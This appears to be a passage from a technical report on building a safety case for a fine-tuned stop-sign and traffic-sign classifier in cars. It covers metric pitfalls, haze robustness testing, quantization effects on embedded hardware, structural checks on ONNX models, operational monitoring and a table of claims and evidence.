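A detector can reach the required average precision and still miss too many stop signs. Average precision is the area under a curve that plots precision, the share of detections that are correct, against recall, the share of signs found. Suppose a detector finds the stop sign in 92 per cent of images and gives all those detections a higher confidence than any false one. Its average precision of 0.92 passes, but the detector fails the requirement to find the sign in 95 per cent of images.

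Position has a similar problem. The score counts a detection as correct if the predicted box overlaps the true one enough, commonly if the area they share is at least half the total area they cover. A box centred on the sign with half the correct area just reaches that threshold, but its sides are 29 per cent too short. If the car judged distance from the size of the box, a sign 40 metres away would seem to be 57 metres away.

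Hawkins proposes justifying the threshold by showing that an overlap poor enough to violate the score requirement also violates the distance requirement. This would prove that a detector with accurate positions meets the score requirement, but the safety case must show the reverse, that a detector which meets the score requirement has accurate positions. The AMLAS guidance warns that relying too heavily on one measure can lead to a system that meets its acceptance criteria but behaves in unintended ways. A team should test each of the three requirements separately.

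The 95 per cent in the first requirement could also apply either to each sign or to all images together. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h and taking ten images a second takes about 58 images over the last 80 metres. Under the first reading, the detector may miss a sign in only two of those images. Under the second, it could miss one sign in 20 throughout the approach, as long as it found the rest every time. That 5 per cent of signs missed is ten times the carmaker's limit of 0.5 per cent.

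#### The range of conditions

The listed levels of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage make 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Hawkins requires images of every combination that can occur. One image of each combination for each of the 43 original classes would make 74,304 images, more than the whole dataset. Even if only half of the combinations can occur, the dataset would average fewer than two images per combination in each class. The developers therefore need to say which combinations they left out and why the remaining ones are enough.

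#### The haze test

The haze test uses a tool that Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, developed to measure how much haze, blur or contrast change an image classifier can tolerate. It blends every pixel x with a fixed haze colour C:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 it is a single solid colour. For each image, the tool repeatedly halves the range of ε until only a narrow range remains, containing a level at which the classifier fails.

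Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, whereas this formula treats all parts of the image alike. The standard definition of visibility in fog, the distance at which 5 per cent of a beam's light remains, gives one way to interpret the result. For a sign 80 metres away, ε = 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres. With a visibility of 100 metres, ε would be 0.91, far above the level at which the model kept its score. Hawkins's stated aim is for the detector to do at least as well in fog as a competent driver, but the example includes no test of drivers.

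The curve may not come from a stop-sign detector. BSI calls the selected network "Model 3b", and in the *DeepCert* experiments, model 3B classifies small images of seven speed-limit signs and is scored on ordinary accuracy. Paterson and colleagues describe the corresponding plot in their AMLAS article as illustrative. It shows what such evidence would look like, and a real project would have to produce its own.

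*DeepCert* can also prove that no haze up to a given level changes a network's answer. For 30 images on the two smallest networks, the proofs gave the same limits as the tests. Proofs about individual pixels are a poor substitute for proofs about haze. On one image, both networks tolerated the same pixel changes, but one withstood a haze level of 0.45 and the other only 0.23.

### From the trained file to the running system

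The network a team tests on a workstation is rarely identical to the one in the car. In the AMLAS example, the developers train with TensorFlow and convert the model to TensorFlow Lite, which stores the weights at lower precision. They then repeat the verification on the car's hardware.

*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) separates the sources of numerical change. A shorter number format rounds the weights and the result of each calculation. A compiler may add the same numbers in a different order, which can alter the rounding. The processor may round once after a multiplication and an addition, or after each of them.

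Their method reserves part of the permitted error for these changes. Suppose the carmaker's test allows four missed stop signs, and the trained model misses two. The test then allows conversion to cause at most two more. If every logit changes by no more than ε, the gap between two logits can shrink by at most 2ε. The team sorts the correctly classified stop signs by logit margin. If the third-smallest margin is 0.3, a conversion that changes every logit by less than 0.15 can cause at most two new misses.

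If the car uses a cost rule, the team has to calculate the margin to that rule's threshold instead. The team can check the size of the changes on unlabelled images too, because this check requires only the outputs before and after conversion.

Valot and colleagues tried this on two helicopter models, one that estimates the aircraft's weight and one that estimates loads. With 32-bit numbers, moving the models to an embedded processor changed their outputs by less than one part in a million on the models' output scale. Both models also passed with a standard 16-bit format, but failed with 12-bit integers and with BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps fewer significant digits. These models estimate quantities rather than choose between classes, so a sign classifier needs its own limits.

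Changing the number format often seems to affect a classifier's output more than changing the processor. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) reports that converting a small image classifier to 8-bit integers changed the same 27 of 1,000 answers on two processors. The original network's average confidence on those 27 images was 0.42, compared with 0.83 overall. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) also found that switching devices changed text classifiers' outputs much less than 8-bit conversion did. The probabilities for a text also depended on the other texts in its batch when the 8-bit version set its scaling during operation, but not when the scaling was fixed. A car that classifies several signs together should be tested for the same effect.

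Software mistakes can reduce accuracy more than rounding does. *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (2026) describes a detector that lost 3.24 percentage points of mean average precision on its target computer. Its developers attribute the loss to two programs resampling images differently. *AIPC* (2026) lists other common problems, including unsupported operations, a changed data layout, and sample images for 8-bit conversion that do not resemble real inputs. After fine-tuning, the carmaker should choose those sample images from its own roads and set the scaling again.

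The comparison can also identify individual images that need attention. *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (2026) compares the probabilities from the full and 8-bit versions of mammogram classifiers and flags answers as unreliable when the difference is large. The method needs no labels, but it cannot detect a mistake that both versions make with the same confidence.

### Checking that only the weights changed

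In *Workflow for Safe-AI*, Veljanovska and Doran (2025) of the Zurich University of Applied Sciences propose a check for the training step. They define the network in ONNX, an open file format for neural networks, before training. They accept that the training software has no safety qualification, and use a separate program to compare the files from before and after training. The program checks the layers, their connections and the settings that training should leave alone. It marks the new file as validated if these match, and lists the differences if they don't.

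A second checker handles networks split between reliable and ordinary hardware. It recombines the two files and confirms that they form the intended network, including any added safety functions. In the paper's application, which recognises industrial shapes, an edge-detecting part of the network runs redundantly and provides a separate check on the shape.

For an adapted sign classifier, the first check would show that the training software had not removed a layer or changed a connection. The carmaker could then more easily reuse evidence about the original model's memory use and supported operations. If the carmaker replaces the map-maker's output layer, it should make the reference file afterwards, or the checker will report the intended change as an error.

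The check does not establish safe behaviour, because the weights determine which sign the network recognises. If someone swapped the labels for the 30 and 80 signs before fine-tuning, the network could learn to mistake each for the other and still pass. A network with a hidden trigger, or one that could no longer recognise "no entry" signs, could also pass. The team could extend the checker to confirm that the frozen weights stayed the same, but they would still need tests to find out how the changed weights affect the network's behaviour.

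### Monitoring in operation

AMLAS requires the system to monitor the assumptions behind the safety case, as well as the model's outputs and internal states. For example, if the developers tested a car's classifier only in daylight, the car can use a light sensor to detect when it should hand control back to the driver. The developers also keep a log of the wrong outputs they expect, so that they can design a safe response to each. Because people do not suddenly disappear, the system might treat a pedestrian as still present if the classifier misses them for a few images.

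A missed stop sign is harder to notice because the classifier's output looks normal. The carmaker can compare the classifier's output with mapped stop junctions and with places where drivers brake, then have people check the disagreements. In 10,000 approaches, a miss rate of 0.2 per cent would produce about 20 misses, and a rate of 0.5 per cent about 50. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each meeting one stop sign an hour, would collect that many approaches in 10 hours of driving. The comparison will still not detect misses at signs that are missing from the map and that drivers also fail to see.

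Paterson and colleagues distinguish this monitoring during use from a slower review of whether the requirements are still right. Such a review of a prostate cancer diagnosis system found a hazard that the original analysis had missed. The system could correctly identify a cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. Better accuracy on the original task would not have revealed this. When a carmaker finds a new kind of failure, it should reconsider its hazard analysis before deciding whether more fine-tuning would help.

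### Claims and evidence for an adapted model

The table sets out a safety case for the carmaker's first release. Later updates can use the same claims, with both the source model and the approved version as baselines.

| Claim | Evidence that carries over | Evidence to repeat | New evidence | What to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The requirements control the hazards | Hazard analysis for unchanged parts of the vehicle | Review of the severity matrix and limits | Analysis of the differences between the old and new uses | Near misses and hazards absent from the analysis |
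| The source model is an acceptable start | Supplier's records of the version, data and training | Check that the file matches those records | Tests for inherited faults and comparison with a network trained from scratch | Faults reported in other products that use the source model |
| The data suit the new use | Descriptions of the source data | Checks of relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness | Fine-tuning images and independent verification images | New sign designs, cameras and road conditions |
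| Fine-tuning reduced dangerous errors | Source model's stored outputs, as a baseline | Full confusion matrix | Image-by-image comparison over several training runs | Dangerous errors of each type |
| Fine-tuning caused no unacceptable damage | None | Regression checks for every class and condition | Analysis of each new dangerous error | Failures on signs that the source model read correctly |
| The adapted model meets its limits | None, although old failures can guide the choice of tests | Error-rate tests after every change of weights | Results on fresh, independently labelled signs | Missed signs per approach and false stops per hour |
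| Stated properties hold for selected images | Definitions of the properties and reusable proof steps | Proofs with the new weights | Proofs for errors that the team has corrected | Inputs outside the ranges assumed in the proofs |
| The car runs the model that passed the tests | Evidence for the compiler and hardware, if both and the architecture are unchanged | Verification on the car's hardware | Comparison of outputs before and after conversion | File checksum, software version and response time |
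| The rest of the car handles the remaining errors | Evidence for unchanged brakes and driver alerts | Integration tests | Tests of the fallback on the adapted model's actual errors | Cases where the classifier and a safeguard fail together |
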